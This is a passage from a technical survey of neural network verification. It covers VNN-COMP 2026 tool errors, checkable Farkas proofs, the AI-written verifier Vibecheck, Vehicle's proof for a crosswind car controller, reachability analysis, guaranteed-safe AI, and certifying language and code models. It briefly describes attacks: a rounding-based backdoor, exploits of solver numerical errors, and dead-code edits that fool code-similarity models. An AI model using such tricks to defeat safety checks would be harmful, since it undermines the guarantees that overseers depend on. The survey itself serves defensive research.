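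Such a translation can use one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, the same numbers as in the benchmark. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause "a or b or not c", the unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

The verifier may choose any input between 0 and 1, so the network must also exclude fractions. For each variable a, the expression

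ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

equals 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and is positive in between. The second output adds up these expressions. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, and any such input is a satisfying assignment for the formula.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer tool called Bright solved all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT solved 89 and made no mistakes.

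A verifier's developers can also look for bugs without knowing the correct verdicts. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the bounds ACT has computed. In the small network with inputs x1 and x2, an upper bound of 1.5 on h1 would be wrong, because h1 = 2 at x1 = x2 = 1. The check can reveal a wrong bound even if the final verdict is right, but it covers only the sampled inputs.

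### Errors in the 2026 competition

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. A tool gains on average from guessing only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

Some tools can guess that well. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and uses an optimiser to search for extreme values. If none of these violates the property, it reports "proved", although its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it for two errors. Even if both errors were false proofs, SobolBox gained 2,040 points from guessing before scaling and lost 300. On a benchmark about image generators, it was credited with nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

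Rounding makes it harder to check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the specification by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. On the small network, for example, y ≤ 2 for every allowed input, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0, where y = 2.0002, as a counterexample.

In 2026 the organisers required every submitted input to satisfy the original specification exactly. They ran the network on each input with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still got full points, but the result could not count against tools that had reported "proved". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the result in very close cases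 may depend on the software.

Their table of "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, lists eight of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Count | Benchmarks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
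| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The category combines wrong verdicts, including false proofs, with correct verdicts of "violated" that lack a valid counterexample. A tool loses points for the second kind of failure, but it would not lead anyone to trust an unsafe network.

Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames "a last minute bug in the counter-example post-processor", which produced invalid counterexamples. This probably explains most of the 955 cases, since the competition did not credit Agate with any valid counterexamples, but it doesn't seem to explain all of them. At least 14 of Agate's errors, based on the counts for each benchmark, concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so no genuine counterexample should have existed. Shriver also notes that Agate could not yet handle strict inequalities in specifications, which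 may account for some of these 14 errors.

The competition report includes no explanation from the NeuralSAT and nnenum developers for their tools' errors. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would probably have finished third. It settled 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances correctly but scored zero on that benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" in the 86 cases it got wrong, it would have gained about 89 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT.

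A tool with a low count may still have produced false proofs. A false proof goes unnoticed if the organisers don't know the answer in advance and no other tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, ACT lost no points for its 200 vision-transformer proofs, but no tool found a counterexample on that benchmark.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can output a proof of its verdict so that users don't have to trust the verifier. A separate program checks the proof, and it can be much smaller than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for a proof.

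The method relies on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then multiplying them by suitable nonnegative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. When branch and bound closes a case, it has in effect shown that the case's constraints allow no counterexample. The proof records the multipliers for each case.

For the small network, a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need y > 2.5, so it would satisfy −y ≤ −2.5. In the case where both ReLUs are on, y = 2x1. The proof uses three inequalities:

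1 × (y − 2x1 ≤ 0)
2 × (x1 ≤ 1)
1 × (−y ≤ −2.5)

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −0.5. This gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so the case contains no counterexample.

The case where h1 is off has not been split on the second ReLU, so its proof uses the upper line h2 ≤ ½(x1 − x2) + 1. Here y = h2, and the inequalities are:

1 × (y − h2 ≤ 0)
1 × (h2 − ½x1 + ½x2 ≤ 1)
½ × (x1 ≤ 1)
½ × (−x2 ≤ 1)
1 × (−y ≤ −2.5)

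They again add up to 0 ≤ −0.5. The checker must also confirm that the upper line is valid for this ReLU's input range and that the cases together cover the whole input region. If a verifier omitted a case, the proof would fail the coverage check even if the multipliers for all the other cases were correct.

The multipliers don't have to be exact. If a solver returned 1.999 instead of 2 in the first proof, the sum would be −0.001x1 ≤ −0.501. Since x1 is at most 1, the left side is at least −0.001, so this is still a contradiction. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the solver can make a proof fail but can't make a false proof pass. This would stop attacks like the one by Zombori and colleagues, which depend on the solver's numerical errors.

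A checker may also have bugs, so in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues proved theirs sound. It checks proofs from Marabou, a verifier built on SMT solving, and is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a tool for proving properties of programs.

The main practical difficulty is the size of the proofs. In the β-CROWN experiments described earlier, the verifier examined about 208,000 cases per property on one network. If each case needed 1,000 multipliers, a single proof would contain about 208 million numbers. A usable system would have to merge cases or leave out constraints that a proof doesn't use.

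Ladner et al. cite work on producing such proofs by Isac et al. (2022), Elboher et al. (2025), and Duong et al. (2026). Ladner et al. describe making proofs mandatory as a long-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules did not require them.

Checked proofs would still not fix the problem that Szász and colleagues found. A proof in exact arithmetic concerns the theoretical network, where an Order3 backdoor is harmless. The proof would cover the deployed network only if the constraints included that network's rounding.

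### Vibecheck

The question of trust is more pressing because a language model wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software whose developers tell a model what they want and leave most or all of the coding to it.

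Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, adjustable slopes like those in α-CROWN, and an integer programming solver. It also has a GPU branch-and-bound procedure that its developers call "maybe new". It scored 2,278.6 points, 97% of the winner's total, and solved every instance on ten of the 24 regular benchmarks. It does not appear in the table of incorrect results.

Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that Bak introduced in 2021. It scored 489.3 points in the same competition, with 58 errors. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and took part in only about half of the benchmarks. Still, the AI-written tool had fewer recorded errors than several tools that had been developed for years.

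The competition provides strong evidence for Vibecheck's 1,161 "violated" verdicts. The organisers ran the network on each counterexample themselves, so this evidence doesn't depend on whether Vibecheck's code is correct.

The evidence for Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs is weaker. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 1,182 instances, and Vibecheck did not claim a proof for any of them. Vibecheck also answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly and made no errors on SoundnessBench, where it left seven of 60 instances unsolved. A verifier that often produced false proofs would almost certainly have failed some of these tests.

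A bug that appears only with an unusual layer or kind of specification could have gone unnoticed. Vibecheck shares much of its method with α,β-CROWN, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. The benchmarks were also public before the final evaluation, so developers could test their tools on them and correct the mistakes they found. Human-written verifiers can also have undetected bugs of this kind, but their developers are more likely to have read all of the code.

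If Vibecheck produced a proof for each of its 1,947 "proved" verdicts, a separate checker could confirm the verdicts, and nobody would need to read Vibecheck's code to trust them. Users would still have to trust the checker and the software that translates the network and its specification into constraints.

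## Specifying and verifying a network inside a control system

When a neural network controls a machine, a safety proof has to cover every step rather than a single run of the network, because each output affects the inputs that follow. Engineers also state safety requirements in metres and seconds, while verifiers work with the rescaled numbers that enter and leave the network. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, addresses both problems, and its developers demonstrated it on a simulated car in a crosswind.

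### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, adapted the car from a 1990 verification problem whose controller was an ordinary program. The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide, and the model covers only its sideways motion. Let p be the car's position relative to the middle of the road, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the latest reading from a position sensor. At each time step the new values are

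w′ = w + δ
p′ = p + v + w′
s′ = p′ + e′
v′ = v + c(s′, s).

Here δ is the change in the wind and e′ is the error in the new reading. The neural controller c receives the new and previous readings and outputs a change in velocity.

The safety property is that |p| ≤ 3 at every step, so the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The proof needs one fact about the network, called the controller lemma:

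if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

An ideal controller would output y − 2x, which equals −x − (x − y). The −x part cancels the car's distance from the middle, and the −(x − y) part cancels its movement since the last reading. The lemma allows the network's output to differ from this ideal by up to 1.25.

### From one step to every step

Daggitt and colleagues proved the safety property by induction in Agda, a proof assistant. The proof needs a condition that each step preserves, as does the proof of Hoare's division program. One condition that works uses q = p + v + w, the position the car would reach at the next step if the wind stayed the same.

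Suppose that |q| < 2, that the car is on the road, and that s is within 0.25 of p. The next position is p′ = q + δ, so |p′| < 3 and the car is still on the road. Both sensor readings therefore lie between −3.25 and 3.25, and the lemma applies. It gives c(s′, s) = s − 2s′ + r for some r with |r| < 1.25. Since v + w′ = p′ − p,

q′ = p′ + v′ + w′
= 2p′ − p − 2s′ + s + r
= e − 2e′ + r,

where e is the error in the previous reading. This is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2 in absolute value, so all three conditions hold again at the next step. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air and with an accurate reading, satisfies them at the beginning.

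The induction works for any function c that satisfies the lemma, so it doesn't refer to the network's weights. Two tools can therefore divide the proof. A proof assistant handles the induction, which neural network verifiers can't do. A verifier proves the lemma for the actual network, which would be too large for a proof assistant to handle. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had only a few hundred neurons.

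### The embedding gap

The car's network does not receive its readings in metres. Ordinary code first rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, using (x + 4)/8. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled readings and y₀ is the output, then 2x − y becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, and the lemma becomes:

if x₀ and x₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ < 5.25.

A road engineer could check the requirement in metres but would struggle to spot a mistake in the rescaled version. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the rescaled numbers with proofs about the physical system. Without one, people usually write the requirement three times, for training, verification and the proof assistant, and rely on their own judgement that the versions agree.

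In Vehicle the user writes the requirement once, in metres, together with the rescaling function. The compiler then produces all three versions.

For training, Vehicle converts the requirement into a loss, a number that measures how false the requirement is, because gradient descent can't improve a plain yes-or-no answer. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) gives one set of rules for this conversion. True counts as 0 and false as 1. For two conditions with values a and b, "both hold" has the value a + b − ab and "at least one holds" has the value ab. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, these are 0.6 and 0.1. Training lowers the loss on sampled inputs, which makes the lemma more likely to hold but doesn't prove it.

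The compiler produces two queries for the verifier Marabou. Marabou searches for allowed inputs that make 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ at most 2.75 in the first query and at least 5.25 in the second. If neither query has a solution, the lemma is true. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

The Agda version states the lemma but treats the network as an unknown function. Agda gets Marabou's stored result from Vehicle instead of repeating the verification. Vehicle compares a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the network file with the one it recorded during verification. If someone retrains the network, the hash changes and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new weights.

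### What the type checker catches

Vehicle's types include the dimensions of each list or table of numbers. If a specification refers to the third input of a network that takes two, the type checker rejects it before verification starts. It also rejects specifications that Marabou can't handle, such as those that multiply two unknowns or mix "for every" with "there exists". It reports where the problem arose, which is useful because some specifications are more than 300 lines long.

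A requirement can have the right types and still be wrong. If the user typed 12.5 instead of 1.25, Vehicle would accept the requirement, and the network would probably pass. The user would discover the mistake in Agda, where the weaker lemma would not support the induction, but a wrong equation for the wind would pass every check.

The final theorem also depends on Marabou and the Vehicle compiler. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the compiler's translations into loss functions and verifier queries are correct, but not its translation into Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) give a written proof for the translation into proof assistants in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, assuming that Vehicle's type checker is correct. They also prove the car safe in three more systems, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL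 and Imandra. So far only the Agda and Rocq versions use Vehicle's stored results.

### Verification as a programming language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues, who include two of Vehicle's developers, argue that research on neural network verification has concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages that connect those algorithms to everything else. They name five needs: specifications with a precise meaning, a way to bridge the embedding gap, agreement between the verified network and the program that runs, proofs that a separate program can check, and training from the same specification. None of the eight tools they compare meets all five. Vehicle meets three, lacking checkable proofs and agreement with the running program, and α,β-CROWN meets none.

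Some network inputs can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 0 and 1. A verifier can treat the two values as separate cases, but the number of cases doubles with each additional input of this type. People therefore usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. A proof over the whole range is still valid because it covers both 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may be meaningless because the real input never takes that value.

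Another problem concerns ONNX, the file format in which most verifiers receive networks. Its documentation describes the convolution operator, a basic part of image classifiers, in one sentence, with no mathematical definition. Two programs can therefore read the same file and compute slightly different functions.

Cordeiro and colleagues propose either one language for the whole process, from training to proof, or formally defined interfaces between existing tools. They make a strong case for being clear about what a verification result means, since a fast verifier is of little use if it checks the wrong property. They are less convincing about what limits progress in the field, because a better language would not have solved the 77 vision-transformer instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved in 2026.

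### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

The field has already acted on part of this criticism by replacing VNN-LIB 1.0, the specification format most verifiers read. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so a property is true if no input fits the description. Version 1.0 had a separate variable for every input and output number, so a robustness property for one small image took a couple of thousand lines.

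*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists more serious faults. Nobody had formally defined the syntax of the earlier version, so different verifiers accepted different variants. Version 1.0 had no types to show whether a number was exact or rounded, and it could describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into a single file, which was not the file they would deploy.

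Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each query means, and Roy and colleagues formalised both in Agda. Each query names its networks and gives the type and dimensions of every input and output. The type "float32", for example, means a 32-bit rounded number. The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as if it used exact arithmetic, so choosing "real" means explicitly accepting the error this introduces. Queries can also refer to values inside a network.

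Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the new features, whereas Roy and colleagues say the arithmetic operators are unchanged from version 1.0. The new grammar does allow a query to multiply two variables, which many verifiers can't handle.

Support for several networks makes relational properties possible, such as those in the monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmarks. A monotonic property compares two runs of the same network. It might require that raising one input, while the others stay the same, never lowers a particular score:

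if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

VNN-LIB 2.0 expresses this by declaring a second network "equal-to" the first. For an isomorphic property, it declares the second network "isomorphic-to" the first, meaning that the two have the same structure but different weights, for example before and after retraining. Such a property might require their outputs to stay within some distance of each other on every allowed input.

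These declarations also let the verifier reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. Bounding the two runs separately often gives bounds that are too loose. In the small example network, y lies between 0 and 2, so separate bounds allow two runs to differ by up to 2 even when their inputs are identical.

Every regular-track benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 specification. The tools handled most of these and used version 1.0 when they didn't recognise something. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

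### Following the closed loop

Unlike Vehicle's method, closed-loop reachability does not need a person to find a suitable lemma and invariant. It starts with the set of all possible initial states, bounds the controller's output over that set, and uses the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each control step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

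Each set may include states that can't occur, and the next step enlarges the error. The car shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose it starts at rest in the middle in still air, with an accurate reading, and has the ideal controller y − 2x. An analysis that keeps a separate interval for each variable gives these results:

| Step | Interval for the car's position | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
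| 2 | −5.5 to 5.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 3 | −23.75 to 23.75 | −1.75 to 1.75 |

The intervals fail at the second step because they don't record that the controller steers against the wind. Practical tools track such dependencies. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes with products and powers of the shared unknowns. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the motion.

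Those two tools took part in the 2026 ARCH competition for systems with neural controllers, along with immrax and JuliaReach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 12 benchmarks, which are unchanged from the previous year. The aim is to show what the tools can do, not to rank them.

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres, and the required distance is about 52 metres. If the following car held its speed, the gap would still be at least 67 metres after 5 seconds. A tool can therefore overestimate the set of reachable states considerably and still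 prove the property.

Different tools may also analyze different systems. immrax can't represent a controller that acts only every 0.1 seconds, so it models the network as responding continuously. Its proofs therefore don't cover what the car might do between two decisions of the real controller.

CORA first simulates random runs to look for violations. If it finds one, it repeats that run with guaranteed bounds, because rounding errors in the simulation could produce a false violation.

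Reachability analysis usually covers a limited period, while the inductive proof for the car covers every step. More computing time would not remove this difference for the crosswind model, because the wind can strengthen by 1 at each step. The set of possible wind speeds and velocities therefore keeps growing, even though the car stays on the road. The inductive proof works because it tracks the quantity q, in which wind and velocity largely cancel.

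### Guaranteed safe AI

The car proof combines a model of the world, a specification, and software that verifies the system against both. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same combination for advanced AI. The world model would describe how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification would define which effects are acceptable, and the verifier would prove that the system meets the specification within that model.

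Critics such as Dickson (2024) doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Even the car model leaves a lot out. It has no positions between time steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out the car leaving the road and returning before the next step. It also sets no limit on the car's sideways velocity, although a real car has one. If the wind changed by 1.5 in one step, a car with q close to 2 would end up nearly 3.5 metres from the middle, off the road.

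Supporters can reply that a world model only needs bounds that contain what will happen, not an exact prediction. The car's theorem covers every sequence of gusts within the bounds, including sequences nobody has seen. Engineers can also widen the bounds. For gusts of up to 1.5, the same induction works if the network stays within 0.75 of the ideal instead of 1.25. The system could also monitor the wind while driving and switch to a simple backup controller when an assumption fails.

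The critics' best answer is that somebody still has to choose the bounds from limited observations, and that a backup may come too late because a single unexpected gust can push the car off the road before the controller acts again. There is also a limit to how wide the bounds can be, since above 2.25, sensor error and wind together can push even the ideal controller's car off the road.

Work in 2026 strengthens the case for formally verifying small control systems. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues proved in Rocq that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely, using a model based on differential equations rather than discrete time steps. They believe it is the first such proof in a general-purpose proof assistant. Teuber and colleagues had already obtained guarantees without a time limit, but they joined the proof about the network to the proof about the physical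 system by hand.

These results don't show that the method extends to general-purpose AI. The car and the cruise controller each have a handful of measurable quantities and a safety requirement that fits on one line. Vehicle's developers acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply to language and computer vision, where nobody has a clear definition of a correct answer. Verifying an AI system that acts by talking to people would also require a model of how those people respond. For now, it is more realistic to follow the developers' suggestion and design a system so that a few critical properties, such as staying on the road, are provable, while the network is optimized for other goals within those limits.

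## Language and code models under word and program edits

A robustness proof for a language or code model covers a set of permitted edits instead of a numerical radius. Its usefulness depends largely on which edits are in the set, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### What replaces the perturbation radius

The most direct replacement is a finite list of allowed substitutions. If three words in a film review each have four acceptable synonyms, each word has five options and the review has 125 versions. A verifier can run the classifier on all of them to prove whether any allowed substitution changes its output. With 20 such words, there are about 95 trillion versions, too many to check individually.

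Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The distance from "robust" to "robot" is 2, because "u" is replaced with "o" and "s" is deleted. Edit distance suits inputs that have no synonyms, such as executable files, but it doesn't measure changes in meaning. Inserting the word "not" is a small edit, even though it can reverse what a sentence says.

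Running the model on every allowed string quickly becomes impossible as strings get longer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers the set of all strings up to a given length. A sound verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs may have to try every string, because the property could fail on any string it skips. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

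The alternative is to work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. A verifier can enclose the embeddings of all allowed substitutes in a box, or in the tighter convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them), and then apply bound propagation as it would to an image.

### Boxes around sentences: safeNLP

The safeNLP benchmark, which α,β-CROWN solved completely in 2026, uses boxes around whole sentences. It draws on two collections, one about users asking a chatbot whether it is human and one about medical queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers varied each sentence of the positive class, such as questions that ask whether the chatbot is a robot. They changed characters and words, and had the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. Another model, Sentence-BERT, supplied the 30-number embeddings. Each specification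 requires the classifier to assign the positive class to every point in the smallest box around the embeddings of all versions of one sentence.

If two versions of a sentence have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest axis-aligned box around them is a square that also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may not resemble either version. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, and 20 versions of a sentence can occupy at most 20 of them. Most of the box probably corresponds to no sentence, so a counterexample found there may be meaningless. If the box also contains the embedding of a sentence from the opposite class, no correct classifier can satisfy the specification.

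The box can also be too small. The designers build it from the versions they generated, so a user's different wording of the question may fall outside it.

*NLP Verification* (2024), which sets out the method behind the benchmark, tries to improve the fit by shrinking boxes until they exclude the opposite class and drawing separate boxes around clusters of sentences. Shrinking has a limit, because very small regions contain almost no sentence embeddings. The benchmark's software, described in *ANTONIO* (2023), can also rotate boxes and retrain the classifier on attacks inside them. These steps reduce the mismatch but don't remove it.

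A safeNLP proof also covers only the classifier that takes Sentence-BERT's embeddings as input. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, while BERT-base, the kind of model that computes the embeddings, has about 110 million. If Sentence-BERT gives a harmless rewording an unusual embedding, the proof remains true but does not apply to that sentence.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Including the language model in the proof means bounding attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the others. For every token i, the model computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are vectors. The score of token i for token j is

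aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(aᵢ₁) + … + exp(aᵢₙ)),

and the output for token i is the weighted average sᵢ₁v₁ + … + sᵢₙvₙ.

In a plain ReLU network, the verifier only multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and all four depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers.

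Let q = 1 + ½e and k = 1 − ½e, where e is the same unknown in both and lies between −1 and 1. Both q and k lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so interval arithmetic bounds their product between 0.25 and 2.25. The exact product is 1 − ¼e², which lies between 0.75 and 1. A zonotope allows only linear terms, but replacing −¼e² with −⅛ + ⅛e′, where e′ is a new unknown between −1 and 1, gives the exact range.

The result is worse when the unknowns differ. If q = 1 + ½e₁ and k = 1 + ½e₂, the product contains the term ¼e₁e₂. Replacing this term with a new unknown gives the product a range of −0.25 to 2.25, while intervals give a tighter lower bound of 0.25. Real queries and keys each depend on hundreds of unknowns, so their products contain tens of thousands of such terms. Most verifiers merge these terms, which discards the connections between them for all later layers.

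Softmax adds exponentials and a division. DeepT, a zonotope verifier for language models from 2021, makes this easier by rewriting each weight as

sⱼ = 1 / (exp(a₁ − aⱼ) + … + exp(aₙ − aⱼ)).

The new form contains only differences between scores, so unknowns that the scores share can cancel. Suppose two tokens have scores a₁ = 1.5 + ½e and a₂ = 0.5 + ½e. Their difference is always 1, so s₁ is fixed at about 0.73. If the verifier used a separate interval for each score, it could only place s₁ between 0.50 and 0.88. The verifier then encloses each exponential and each reciprocal between two parallel lines, much as a zonotope encloses a ReLU. The verification library boundlab takes its lines for the exponential from DeepT.

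DeepT's average certified radius was 28 times that of the best earlier method. It could also prove that a classifier keeps its answer when any word of a long text is replaced by a synonym, and checking this by enumeration would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify fairness by checking that the set of possible outputs does not overlap a set declared unsafe.

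Because softmax weights add up to 1, a verifier can rule out some combinations that their separate ranges would allow. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three tokens:

0.5 ≤ s₁ ≤ 0.7
0.3 ≤ s₂ ≤ 0.5
0.2 ≤ s₃ ≤ 0.4

The first token always gets at least 0.2 more weight than the second. The weights sum to 1, and s₁ and s₃ take up at least 0.7 between them, so s₂ is at most 0.3, while s₁ is at least 0.5. Judging by the ranges alone, s₁ and s₂ could both be 0.5, but s₃ would then have to be 0.

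*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the best possible bound on the output of softmax attention for a verifier that knows only an interval for each score. Suppose each token's value is a single number vⱼ, and let m be the average of these values under the softmax weights sⱼ. Raising the score aⱼ changes m at the rate sⱼ(vⱼ − m), so it raises m exactly when vⱼ is above m. At the maximum, every token with a value above m therefore has its highest score, and every token with a value below m has its lowest. The verifier only has to try each way of splitting the sorted list of values in two, which for 100 tokens means about 100 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰. A tighter bound would need information about how the scores depend on each other. The method was tested on small attention-based image classifiers.

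Some image classifiers use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast their outputs can change. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against this approach for language models, because the bound forces attention to spread its weight evenly, while many tasks need attention to switch sharply from one token to another. The bound also relies on distances between embeddings, which are a poor guide to which strings are similar.

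### The largest language models with certificates

Zhang and colleagues report what they believe is the first verification of GPT-2 from embeddings to output, using the 124-million-parameter version. Their method represents sets of possible values with zonotopes extended to include products of unknowns, so it can keep the cross terms that ordinary zonotopes merge. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks showed that at most 90.9% could be certified. Each sample took about 45 minutes, and the numbers they give for the method's internal matrices imply inputs of only eight tokens.

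Within each region, every number in every embedding may change by up to 0.001 or 0.002, which is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No region contains a second sentence, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. An experiment on the much smaller BERT-tiny suggests how much this matters. Two attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) passed every check within the 0.002 region. When Zhang and colleagues instead used a region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, they could certify which token got the most attention in only 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other.

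The certificates for several layers are also not proofs. To follow a set through many layers, the method approximates the layers with a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. A proved allowance exists, but the reported results use a smaller one, which is estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues call the results sound because attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials. That is good evidence, but a verifier is usually called sound only if its bounds are proved rather than estimated from samples.

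Their results for GPT-2's first layer don't have this weakness. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads there that detect repeated names. On 60 test sentences and at a radius of 0.0005, one head provably kept its attention on the same token every time. The other provably did so in only 1.7% of cases, although both had appeared to detect repeated names on single inputs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify smaller networks over larger regions. They enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex hull, so real paraphrases lie inside the region. They verify one component at a time because verifiers, they state, "do not scale yet to the full model". Researchers train simplified networks to imitate a layer and make its features readable, and the proof bounds how far such an imitation can differ from the original layer. They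 do this mainly for GPT-2, but also for components of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

These component proofs do not yet combine into a proof about a whole model. That would require each block's possible outputs to fall within the set of inputs that the next block's proof covers. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, that set is about five times too small.

Some of the properties Ladner and Althoff would like to prove are false, so even a stronger verifier could not prove them. Replacing one word with a synonym from a standard dictionary changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may not be errors, because the best next word may depend on which synonym came before it, whereas a classifier's label should not depend on the choice of synonym.

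ZonoGPT, which Duong, Le and Nguyen presented in 2026, is a further attempt to extend zonotope methods to large GPT models.

### Edits that preserve a program's behaviour

Programs, unlike sentences, have an exact definition of "same meaning". Two programs are equivalent if they behave alike on every input, and a semantics-preserving edit turns a program into an equivalent one. Common examples are renaming a variable throughout its scope, inserting dead code (code that never runs or has no effect), and swapping two statements that don't depend on each other.

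Certificates cover a fixed list of behavior-preserving program edits because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. Given any program P, we can write a program A that returns 0 for every input n, and a program B that runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has stopped and 0 otherwise. A and B are equivalent exactly when P never stops, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

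The set of permitted edits varies widely between studies. According to *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), one early study used six kinds of edit and another used fifteen, but neither guaranteed that the edited code was something a programmer would write. The lack of that guarantee matters more for measuring everyday reliability than for security, since an attacker has no reason to write natural code.

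*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) defines an attacker who may apply any sequence of k edits from a list. A model is k-robust if no such sequence changes its answer. Even short sequences are too numerous to enumerate, because a single renaming has as many variants as there are possible names. The paper reports large empirical gains in robustness from training models against this attacker, but gives no proof of robustness.

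*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) tested models that predict a method's name from its code and had not been trained to resist such program edits. The edits changed their outputs in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are long out of date, but later kinds have similar weaknesses. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) studied models that compare compiled functions, which analysts can use to find copies of known code. Its attack copies a few instructions from an unrelated function into the function under attack and places a jump in front of them so that they never run. The model then rates the two functions as similar. The attack often transfers to other models with a similar design.

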